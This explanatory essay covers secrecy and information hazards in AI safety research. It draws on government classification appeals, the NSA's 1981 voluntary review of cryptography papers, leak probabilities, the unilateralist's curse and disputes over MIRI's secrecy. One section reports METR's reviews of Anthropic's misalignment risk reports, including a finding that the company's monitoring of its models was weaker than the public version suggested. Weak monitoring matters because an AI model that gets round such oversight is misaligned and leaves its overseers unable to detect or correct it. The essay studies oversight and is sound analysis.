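Unlike inspectors and cleared scientists, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel can order an agency to release a document, and its rulings are public. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which provides the panel's staff, reported that in fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals, covering 33 documents, from people who had asked for declassification.

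| Panel's decision | Documents | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Released in full | 20 | 140 |
| Released in part | 6 | 258 |
| Kept secret | 7 | 38 |

The panel therefore released at least part of 79 per cent of the documents. That figure can't be used as an error rate for all official secrets, because the appeals are probably not a representative sample. According to LLRX's *Unlocking History*, a small group of historians and other researchers files most of them, and they presumably pick documents that they have some chance of getting released. The documents are also old. One set, released in full, concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961. Officials may have been right to classify it then, and the appeal shows only that the secrecy lasted too long.

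People who already have access to a secret rarely take a dispute to the panel. The panel heard one such challenge that year, from someone at the NSA. It upheld the agency's decision but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were secret.

Most appellants get no decision for years. ISCAP's *Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), a presentation by the panel's staff, shows the backlog growing from 221 appeals in fiscal year 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, while the number of decisions fell. About 1,200 appeals were still waiting in 2024. That year the panel received 34 new appeals, decided 14 and closed another 44 that were ineligible or withdrawn. At that rate, it would need about 50 years to clear the backlog.

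ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026) announced new procedures for the panel that hears declassification appeals. More than half of the waiting cases had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline, and many had never received a first decision. The panel can now vote to send these cases back to the agency. Its staff will track whether the agency answers and look for appeals whose outcome could settle many others. These changes should shorten the panel's backlog, but requesters whose cases are sent back must wait again for the agency that missed the original deadline.

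It is much harder to say how much the government classifies. In fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 officials who could classify new information, but most classified documents come from the far larger number of people who copy existing markings into new documents. In the mid-2010s agencies reported tens of millions of these decisions a year, and those counts were rough. Even spending is uncertain. Agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that they had spent $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office could not tell whether spending had really changed that much or whether agencies had only changed how they recorded it.

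People who have read many secrets often say that officials classify too much. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been secret. The oversight office lists overclassification among the system's longstanding problems. In 2024 it checked nine of the guides that staff use to decide what to classify, and found faults in eight. Three lacked specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the user's judgment.

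Automatic declassification at 25 years should correct many of these mistakes without an appeal, but agencies first review the records for material that qualifies for an exemption. This work took the equivalent of 390 full-time employees in 2024. The State Department had so many old diplomatic cables that it could no longer rely on people to read them all. It began testing AI review in 2022 and had put 450,000 cables through it by June 2024. Congress can also ask the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) for help with important historical records, and both chambers made requests for 2026, but the board can only recommend a release.

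### Who can overrule a researcher

An AI safety researcher can withhold an idea they consider too dangerous to share without an official's agreement. MIRI's policy named no reviewer, and Conjecture's coordinator was its own chief executive. No court or panel hears complaints from outside, and those who might complain usually have no list of what is being kept secret. Outsiders can ask to see the idea, persuade a funder to ask, or try to discover it themselves.

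Being unable to appeal does less damage than in government, because the decision binds fewer people. MIRI could not stop an outsider from publishing the same idea, whereas the Atomic Energy Act applies to outsiders too. But an informal rule can have much more force in a community where a few people control most of the money.

Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, work on preventing engineered pandemics. In 2023 one of them described how this biosecurity community decided what it could discuss. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which had also been MIRI's main funder, in effect controlled all the community's recruitment and training. They were more cautious about information hazards than some experts elsewhere, and so busy that newcomers could not learn their reasoning in conversation, let alone criticise it. Nobody had appointed them as censors,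 but someone who wanted a career in the field had good reason to accept their judgement.

Even senior people disagreed about what was hazardous. Newcomers learned a short list of projects that everyone considered safe to mention, mainly protective equipment and ultraviolet light for disinfecting air. One researcher was tired of newcomers asking which of the two to work on.

Secrecy also made it hard for outsiders to judge the community's proposals. According to an estimate in the 2023 account, high-quality powered respirators for 1 per cent of the world's population would cost $40 billion, at $500 each, and would last about five years. To decide whether this was worth the money, a government would need to know what kind of pathogen the respirators were for and why ordinary measures would fail, but advocates were reluctant to discuss those details. A sympathetic professor at a leading university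 could not see how they expected to solve a problem whose nature they could not discuss.

This is one person's account, with supporting quotations from a few unnamed colleagues, and it does not show that the funder's staff were wrong about any particular danger. A grantmaker at another organisation agreed that the field was too opaque but blamed information hazards for only part of it. Writing things up also takes time, and frankness can upset donors or cause bad publicity. An outsider cannot easily tell whether silence is due to these reasons or to a real hazard.

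The account also contrasts biosecurity with AI alignment, which it describes as having a thriving public debate online. AI safety researchers can post an argument without a funder's approval, and many do. The comparison therefore fits a single organisation, or researchers who depend on one funder, better than it fits the whole field.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and reviews developers' safety claims, has a role at AI companies somewhat like JASON's in government. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low.

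Three METR researchers read the internal version and published their assessment on October 20 as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They based it only on that document and had no wider access to the company. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

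Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have corrected the mistake by reading more carefully. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that a reader without access to the private material has to presume that the company is not silently omitting the worst.

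Anthropic then announced on October 15 that six METR staff could now use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). It gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic kept the right to redact information that was not already public and used it to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

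That is the usual argument for withholding a capabilities insight. A company would also withhold one to protect its trade secrets, so readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence Anthropic would have published if it had no competitors. METR got permission to reveal that evidence had been redacted, whether its findings depended on the redactions, and roughly what kinds of evidence were missing. But METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts, who will not see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

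Even with access, METR disagreed with Anthropic on some points. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the August report, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of the February report, it concluded from private material that the report did not support its own conclusion. METR then prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public version accordingly.

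*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. The essay appeared in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot send its supervisors away. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the people it evaluates, with ties that might require an accountant to give up a client's audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

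METR's published disagreements are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. But while METR can tell the public that Anthropic removed something important, it has no authority to make the company put it back. METR was also testing whether Anthropic's models were safe enough. Nobody outside the company ruled on whether the redacted evidence was dangerous to publish, which is what a critic of an information-hazard norm wants to know. That would require a reviewer whose job was to decide what should be redacted.

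### Review boards

*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, examines how biologists, computer security researchers and nuclear scientists handle dangerous findings, and makes recommendations for AI developers. Each developer would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a paper or sharing a model. A Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with members from the developer's safety and security teams, would review these decisions.

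A board of this kind can stop a careless researcher from publishing something dangerous, but it is less useful for correcting an overcautious one, because its members are employees whose job is to prevent harm. They risk a public mistake if they approve a dangerous publication, while probably nobody will find out if they suppress a harmless one. Outside reviewers can have the same bias if they benefit from secrecy, as the NSA did when cryptographers were asked under a 1981 scheme to send it their papers before publication.

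A board's agreement to withhold an idea gives outsiders stronger evidence of danger if the board often refuses to withhold harmless ideas. Suppose that 30 per cent of the ideas researchers want to withhold are dangerous, and that the board agrees to withhold 90 per cent of those. If it also agrees to withhold 60 per cent of the harmless ones, an idea it withholds has a 39 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it agrees to withhold 20 per cent of the harmless ones, the chance rises to 66 per cent.

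Outsiders could not measure these error rates directly, but a board could publish how many claims it heard and how many it rejected, as the government's appeals panel does. A board that had never rejected a claim would deserve little trust. Outsiders would still have to believe that researchers brought their secrets to the board and that its members understood the ideas.

### Trusted outside readers

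An organisation could instead show a secret to someone it does not employ, as Conjecture planned to do before publishing anything. If a claim of danger is disputed, it would be better to consult that person earlier, when the organisation decides to withhold the idea, because outsiders worry about ideas that are wrongly withheld and never considered for publication.

The reader can confirm that a secret exists, that it is not already in the literature and that the stated danger is plausible. Such a check would have quickly ruled out many of the "secret" ideas that Millidge later found in old papers. The reader can also say whether a public document leaves out anything that would change its conclusions. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that none of the redacted material was important to its conclusions except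 where noted. An outsider who trusts METR can therefore tell which redactions matter to those conclusions.

The check depends on that trust, and the organisation usually chooses the reader. The findings would be more convincing if a critic could choose the reader from a list that both sides accepted, or if two readers with different views about secrecy had to report separately. Each additional reader might leak the idea, so this kind of review suits a few important disputes better than routine decisions. Capabilities researchers may be the most competent judges, but also the people the organisation least wants to inform.

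### Sealed and dated records

Wasil and colleagues also recommend that developers store withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories. Scientists have long done this on paper. In October 1939 Joliot, Halban and Kowarski, who had refused Szilard's pact that spring, left a sealed note on chain reactions with the Academy of Sciences in Paris, which opened it after the war.

An organisation can now do the same without giving anyone the document. It runs the text through a hash function, a program that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters called a digest, and publishes only the digest. Changing a single letter produces a completely different digest, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly write another text with the same digest. When the organisation releases the document, anyone can compute its digest and compare it with the published one. The organisation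 should add a long random number to the text before hashing it, because otherwise people who suspected what a short note contained could test their guesses until one matched.

The digest proves that the organisation had exactly that text by the date of publication. This protects a researcher's claim to priority and prevents anyone from rewriting a prediction after the event. The digest gives no evidence that the idea works or that it was dangerous, and until the organisation opens the record, outsiders cannot tell whether the text contains a breakthrough or something trivial.

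An organisation can also easily mislead people with sealed records by opening only the flattering ones. If it seals 20 unrelated predictions, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 per cent. It can then open only the correct ones as proof of its foresight. To prevent this, it could put all its digests in one public list and promise to open every record eventually. Outsiders could then count the records that remained sealed, although they would still have to trust that the organisation had left nothing important off the list.

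### Fixed release dates

A promise to eventually open records means little without a date. Computer security researchers often set a deadline when they report a flaw. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline lets outsiders see whether Project Zero keeps to its policy.

Software flaws can often be fixed within 90 days, but no similar fix would protect the world from a cheaper way to train AI. Anyone setting a release date for a capabilities insight therefore has to guess when others will have found it or when it will no longer matter. Releasing it too early does the harm that the researcher feared, while waiting 25 years, the usual maximum for American classification, would be too late to correct any mistake in AI research that matters now.

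A shorter deadline with a limited right to extend it would reduce both risks. An organisation might promise to publish an idea after two years unless an outside reader who has seen it agrees in writing that it is still dangerous. It would also promise to announce each extension without describing the idea. Outsiders could then check whether it met its deadlines and count the extensions, but they would have to take the reader's word that the extensions were necessary. The organisation could also break its promise, since no law would compel it to publish.

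## Whether a secret holds without legal force

Usually no criminal law requires an AI safety organisation's staff to keep its ideas secret, either. When Conjecture drafted its policy, it calculated how likely 30 people were to keep secrets that all of them knew. If each person has a 99 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 74 per cent. It falls to 21 per cent if each person's chance is 95 per cent, and to 4 per cent if each person's chance is 90 per cent.

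### The arithmetic of leaks

Conjecture multiplied the 30 probabilities together, so the middle figure is 0.95<sup>30</sup>. This is correct only if one person's lapse doesn't change the chance of anyone else's. Colleagues share managers, friends and chat channels, so their lapses probably come in clusters. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or nobody does, the chance of keeping the secret stays at 95 per cent however many people know it.

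Most companies would fall somewhere in between. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that its culture is careful, with each person having a 99 per cent chance of keeping its secrets, or careless, with each having a 91 per cent chance. The average is still 95 per cent, but the chance that all 30 people keep the secrets is now about 40 per cent, almost double Conjecture's figure. That chance is 74 per cent if the culture is careful and 6 per cent if it is careless, so the company would do well to find out which it has.

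Telling fewer people helps unless lapses are perfectly correlated. If five people each have an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret, all five will keep it 77 per cent of the time, which is a good argument for Conjecture's need-to-know rule. But even a small group becomes less likely to keep a secret as time passes. If each of the five has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it in any one year, the chance that all five keep it for ten years is about 60 per cent. Conjecture also expected 100 secrets to be harder to keep track of than one, so it grouped ideas by project, although this meant treating some harmless ideas as secret.

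Nobody has measured any of these percentages, and the formula covers only the first lapse. A friend who hears the secret may not repeat it. For example, the physicist in Illinois whom Szilard confided in during 1939 told nobody.

### When one optimist is enough

People can also reveal a secret deliberately because they think the world will be better for it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modelled a group in which everyone wants only the common good and any member can act alone. Each person estimates the value of publishing, with some random error. If publishing would in fact do harm, and each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking it would do good, then the chance that at least one of them publishes is

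1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

Suppose 20 people know a dangerous idea and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that someone does is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent, even though on average 19 of the 20 would judge correctly. This is the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic member decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be. The calculation again assumes that people judge independently. Researchers who have read the same arguments will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that at least one publishes.

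In principle, people can correct for the curse without talking to one another if each imagines being the most optimistic person in the group and asks whether they would still want to publish. In one version of the model, someone who alone knows the idea should publish if the estimated benefit is above zero, but if four people know it, each should wait until the estimate is as large as one standard deviation of the error in their estimates. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do this calculation in real life. Under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought," they suggest simpler rules, such as deferring to an existing institution, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go.

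Scientists have kept to a shared restriction without a law. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines in February 1975. But it lasted less than a year, and people knew the conference would end it. It also restricted experiments, which are harder to hide than conversations.

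Conjecture's policy guards against the unilateralist's curse, where one person's misjudgement can release a harmful secret, by requiring every member of a project to agree before anything becomes public. But this rule lets one person's misjudgement block the release of a harmless secret. If 20 people know a secret and each has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent, whether the mistake is releasing a harmful secret or blocking a harmless one. A majority vote would avoid both problems, as long as the losers accepted the result.

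The usual objection is that some people were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, although most people with access to them presumably thought this would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, on the historical record, it is not clear that their advice would have improved matters. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, quotes this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were often too deferential to authority, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right level of independence. Scientists today win prizes for being first and have little reason to be deferential. Machine-learning researchers also have strong career incentives to publish, so the curse probably does more harm in their field than it did in the past.

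### Rediscovery and punishment

Even if everyone who knows an idea stays silent, someone else may think of it. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that fission released more neutrons than it used up, realised that this might lead to a bomb, and at first decided to tell nobody. He assumed that others were doing similar experiments, and groups in Paris and at Columbia were. After war broke out, he told colleagues in Britain because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. George Thomson had already warned the British government that spring, so Bostrom and colleagues go too far when they credit Rotblat's decision with triggering the British project.

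Discretion cannot keep an idea secret if an outsider rediscovers it. In the example of the 20 people, there is a 36 per cent chance that none of them publishes. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that an outsider finds the idea over the same period, the chance that it stays secret falls to 18 per cent. Even if all 20 were certain not to publish, that chance would be only 50 per cent.

A law can stop outsiders from spreading an idea, though no punishment can stop them from having it. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute. The Atomic Energy Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction against someone who is about to break it. An AI safety organisation has no such powers over an outsider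 who rediscovers its idea, because the outsider never promised to keep it secret.

The organisation has more power over its own staff, but much less than a government. An official who leaks can go to prison or lose their clearance, which rules out every job that requires one. Conjecture relies mostly on dismissal and the threat to a leaker's reputation, which should deter people who want to stay in alignment research. These sanctions should matter much less to someone leaving for a large AI developer, where knowing how to train models faster is an advantage.

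American law gives companies some help in keeping secrets. Taking a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit is a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. But the law covers theft, so it probably would not apply to a researcher who publishes an idea out of conviction or mentions it over dinner. Competitors also remain free to discover the same idea independently.

### How long the bomb's secrets lasted

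Prison terms did not keep the secrets of the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union. Ord used the record of Soviet espionage against the American and British programmes to estimate that key ideas leaked within two months to two years. Britain's MAUD report, which summarised the country's research on the bomb, was completed in July 1941, and Moscow had a summary by September. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team, handed over very detailed information on the implosion bomb in October 1945, three months after the first test. Ord's upper limit may be slightly low, because Soviet physicists learned of plutonium's usefulness from spies in March 1943, nearly three years after Turner predicted it in May 1940.

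Harsher punishment might not have helped much, because many of the spies believed they were doing the right thing. Soviet recruiters rarely offered physicists money because they found it more effective to appeal to "higher feelings" such as the good of the world. Some spies were disgusted when recruiters tried to pay them. In effect, the spies were unilateralists, except that they informed one government instead of the public. Punishment also came late. Britain imprisoned Fuchs in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

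Ord accepts that the Soviet Union may have had unusual advantages, since it had built up spy networks before the war and communism appealed to many Western intellectuals. The estimate also leaves out any secret that no spy obtained, because such a secret has no leak date. Germany and Japan appear to have learned little through espionage, and hardly anything reached the American public before Hiroshima, although about half a million people worked on the project at some point. Together, the law, compartmentalisation and wartime loyalty were therefore fairly good at preventing publication but bad at stopping a few determined people from informing one government. The spies' success is more relevant to an AI safety organisation that fears a single well-funded rival, while the silence of the rest of the workforce offers some encouragement to one that mainly fears publication.

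Part of the wartime silence was voluntary. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) compares several American attempts at voluntary censorship. During the First World War, the government asked reporters to follow rules from the State, War and Navy departments, but this mostly failed because the information appeared in publications that had not joined. A Commerce Department office that tried from 1954 to stop businesses from sending unclassified strategic data abroad also had little success. Compliance was generally good in the Second World War, when the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code identifying which kinds of military information might help the enemy. Conjecture's default of secrecy for new projects is much less specific, and an outside researcher would struggle to tell whether a particular paper complied with it.

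### The cryptographers' voluntary review

The closest precedent in cryptography for an AI safety norm is a scheme in which American researchers sent their papers to the NSA before publication, although no law required them to. It followed several years of conflict. Pierce reports that in 1975 the NSA tried to stop the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the research at American universities, from funding any cryptography research. The foundation's lawyers found no legal basis for this.

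In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only a home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that papers at a forthcoming symposium might break the arms-export law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the symposium went ahead, but that professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally. A Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. In May 1978 a nonbinding Justice Department memorandum concluded that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private researchers from disclosing their own ideas about cryptography.

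The NSA had doubtful legal authority over academic papers when its director, Bobby Inman, asked for a dialogue. According to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, Inman warned that the agency might seek new legislation if the two sides could not agree. At his request, the American Council on Education, a university association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group did not seek clearances, so it could not see the evidence for the agency's fears, and it accepted the need for some restrictions only as a working hypothesis.

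The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary and partly because it thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. In 1981 it recommended the following rules for a trial:

- The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts at the same time as they sent them to a journal.
- It would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays that it wanted.
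- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
- Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or to accept the result.

George Davida, whose cipher device the government had briefly made secret in 1978, was the only member to dissent. He thought nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step to a compulsory one. He also argued that leaving private companies open to electronic espionage endangered the country more than publishing encryption research did.

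By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA saw national security problems in two of them, and everyone involved was satisfied with how both were resolved. Wallerstein describes a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share. Pierce judged in 1984 that the scheme had failed and that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it, but that phrase comes from a book published in 1982, when the scheme had barely started. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the scheme, originally a two-year trial, was still in effect, that the NSA had requested only a few changes, and that there seemed to be no lasting harm to academic research. It is unclear when the scheme ended.

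The scheme probably lasted partly because it required little of authors, who had to send one more copy of a manuscript and usually heard no objection. It was also less voluntary than it looked. Pierce reports that the NSA responded to early non-cooperation by threatening to enforce restrictive laws, and the agency was reviewing government grant applications in the same field.

The NSA was not entirely satisfied either. It worried most about a "blockbuster", a paper with a radical breakthrough that might get past the reviewers, and it expected this to become more likely as more people entered the field. AI safety researchers have the same problem, since a norm that covers 99 of 100 results may miss the only one that matters. Whoever writes a blockbuster also has the most to gain from publishing quickly.

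Wallerstein cautioned that cryptography was an unusually easy case. The NSA's reviewers were experts who used cryptography themselves, the researchers mostly knew one another, and troublesome papers were rare. Machine-learning researchers publish tens of thousands of papers a year, and no public agency uses their results as directly as the NSA used cryptography.

### From journal editors to preprint servers

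A breach in 1989 showed that the scheme could do little about someone who rejected it. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, had written a paper on fast, cheap encryption in software and given it to several colleagues to review. In the New York Times article *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, Markoff (1989) reported that Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish the paper. The agency said it had no record of a review. A reviewer concerned about the restriction gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, who sent it over a computer network to more than 8,000 sites worldwide.

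Merkle wrote to the sites to say that this was wrong, but could not get the paper back. Gilmore faced no criminal charges, and Xerox decided not to sue. The release was a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, because several people had the paper and it took only one reviewer and one recipient to release it. The NSA told Markoff that it approved about 93 per cent of the papers it received, so the scheme still seemed to work for authors who chose to use it.

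The law could not have retrieved the paper either. In July 1986 Adi Shamir and two colleagues in Israel applied for an American patent on a method of proving identity without revealing the secret that proves it. They lectured on it that summer in Israel, Europe and the United States. In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the US Army's request. The inventors had to warn every American they had told about the method that disclosing it could bring two years in prison. Landau reports that the government later lifted the order, officially because the inventors were not American, and that the NSA seems to have helped persuade it to do so.

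Breit's committee mostly avoided the unilateralist's curse in 1940 because it worked through journal editors. Twenty people might know a result, but only a few editors could make it widely available, so one optimistic author could not do so alone.

Much of that control was already gone under the cryptographers' scheme, because authors sent papers to the NSA and the journal at the same time, and the journal was free to print them regardless of the NSA's response. Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before journal review, have weakened it further. Their moderators generally check that a paper is on topic and looks like serious research, often within a few days, but they do not usually consider whether publishing it is wise. An author they reject can post the same paper on a personal website, where anyone may copy it before a critic has time to object.

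Journals can still agree to be careful. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought might help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals began screening for papers that were especially easy to misuse. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as an informal rule that may have reduced the unilateralist's curse. In AI, a journal's refusal would do much less, because researchers routinely read preprints months before the published version. The employer is now the nearest equivalent to an editor. A large AI developer can require its staff to get approval before they publish, and it controls the computers on which they test their ideas. But each company decides only for itself, so if ten companies have the same idea, any one of them could release it.

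### How American law reached AI in 2026

In 2026 the American government began to use law, and the threat of it, to control the release of advanced AI models. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Outsiders cannot easily check how the framework operates, since the administration was refusing to release information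 about it, according to The Information (November 2026).

Both measures apply to models rather than ideas. The framework gives officials access to systems that companies have already trained, and the order of June 12 took two such systems off the market. Neither measure stopped Anthropic's researchers from discussing how they had built those two systems. An alignment researcher who thought of a cheaper training method could have posted it online that same week without violating either measure. The legal position in America therefore changed little in June for the kind of secret that MIRI and Conjecture wanted to keep.

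Export controls could in principle go further, because they can cover technical data as well as products. Pierce notes that in August 1982 three government departments got more than 100 unclassified papers removed from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego by threatening penalties under the arms-export rules. But the Commerce Department's present rules generally exempt information that is already public. A rule against publishing an idea about how to train AI would also face the constitutional objection that the Justice Department raised in 1978.

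Cryptography is the field where the government has come closest to controlling ideas. The NSA has asked AI companies for a research pause that applies even to discoveries nobody has made yet. If the agency also gets a first look at significant findings, the arrangement will resemble the 1981 review, with a few companies in place of a few dozen academics. The companies also have more to lose by refusing than a professor did, because the government has already shown it can take a company's best models off the market.

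## What secrecy between colleagues does to judgement

A secrecy rule limits what colleagues can tell one another, which makes it harder for them to correct one another's mistakes. Kantrowitz made this argument about government weapons programmes. In AI safety, the most detailed complaint of this kind comes from a former MIRI researcher.

### Taylor's account of 2017

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 until June 2017, so her October 2021 account, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, covers the months when MIRI was starting to keep some research private. This was more than a year before MIRI announced its nondisclosed-by-default policy. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a nonprofit that taught workshops on reasoning and shared much of MIRI's social circle.

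Taylor recalls that MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI much sooner, and that MIRI then became very secretive. Many researchers had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She and others were told not to ask colleagues what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to admit to having one. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor's December 2021 follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, identifies the executive as Nate Soares, who was also her manager.

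Taylor was also discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a serious public conversation about the question would make AI come sooner and be more dangerous. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was.

Discouraging that post could distort judgement more than hiding a technical result would. If researchers who doubt that AGI is close can't argue the point in public, one of the beliefs behind the secrecy gets less criticism than other beliefs. Soares remembers Taylor arguing that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes, and AI's rapid progress since 2017 favours MIRI's leaders in that disagreement. But nobody could have known in 2017 that this progress would come, and a belief that justifies a burdensome policy needs critics even if it later proves correct.

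A few months after leaving MIRI, Taylor had a severe mental-health crisis. She thinks the secrecy was one of many influences that contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known writer in the same community, mainly blamed a group of acquaintances outside MIRI, though he said he lacked hard evidence for some of this. Taylor disputed his explanation. These posts can't establish what caused her illness, but her description of the rules can be accurate whatever the cause.

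### What others at MIRI remembered

Soares replied to the follow-up after checking that Taylor did not object. His account of the secrecy rules differed from hers. He thought many of her claims were "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and he warned that his own memory was fallible.

| | Taylor | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Leaders announced the rule at a meeting | Researchers wanted to do some closed research, and everyone discussed how private it should be |
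| Content | Researchers must not ask what others are working on | Nobody has to reveal whether they are doing closed research |
| Soares's role | Connecting people whose projects were similar | Helping anyone who had trouble with a privacy question |
| Open work | People discouraged her from publishing, especially about timelines | Researchers could publicise their own work with his full support |

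Taylor answered that she specifically remembered the meeting. She had complained about the rule and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. Another researcher, who had worked at MIRI for almost exactly the same period, agreed that it became more secretive but could not recall anyone forbidding them to know, in broad terms, what a colleague was doing. This researcher admitted to sometimes being coy about whether they knew any secrets.

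All three wrote roughly four years later, and none quoted a written rule. They may be describing the same events. If a manager says that nobody has to reveal a secret project, a cautious listener may conclude that asking is wrong. Written access documents like Conjecture's would have prevented at least this misunderstanding.

Taylor and Soares also disagreed about a remark on AGI. Taylor remembered Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build it had probably already been published, and that someone only had to put them together. He would not explain how, because that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out herself. She had studied machine learning at Stanford and thought it ridiculous to expect this of her. She thought he was implying that he already had a design.

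Soares remembered saying in exasperation, during an argument about timelines, that for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in the literature. He did not think this especially likely, and he had no design. He guessed that Taylor had also misunderstood an exercise he often recommended, in which researchers try every six months or so to outline a program for a safe AGI, to find out exactly where they are confused. Taylor added his denial to her post but maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable at the time.

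People misunderstand their managers in open workplaces too, but there they can ask a colleague what the manager meant. At MIRI, some people did have secrets, so it was plausible that Soares had one. A person with a dangerous design would also have refused to give details. This uncertainty allows people to gain the status that Millidge described by claiming secret knowledge.

Taylor pointed out that people can prove they have secret knowledge without revealing it. Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians won public contests with methods they kept to themselves. In 1535, Niccolò Tartaglia solved all 30 of a rival's problems with a secret method for cubic equations. Taylor thought that people at MIRI with hidden insights could similarly have won bets or arguments against doubters. One of her critics replied that an organisation hiding a route to AGI would have every reason not to advertise it.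 That is a good reason not to offer outsiders proof, but colleagues who have to live with the secrecy have a stronger claim to some.

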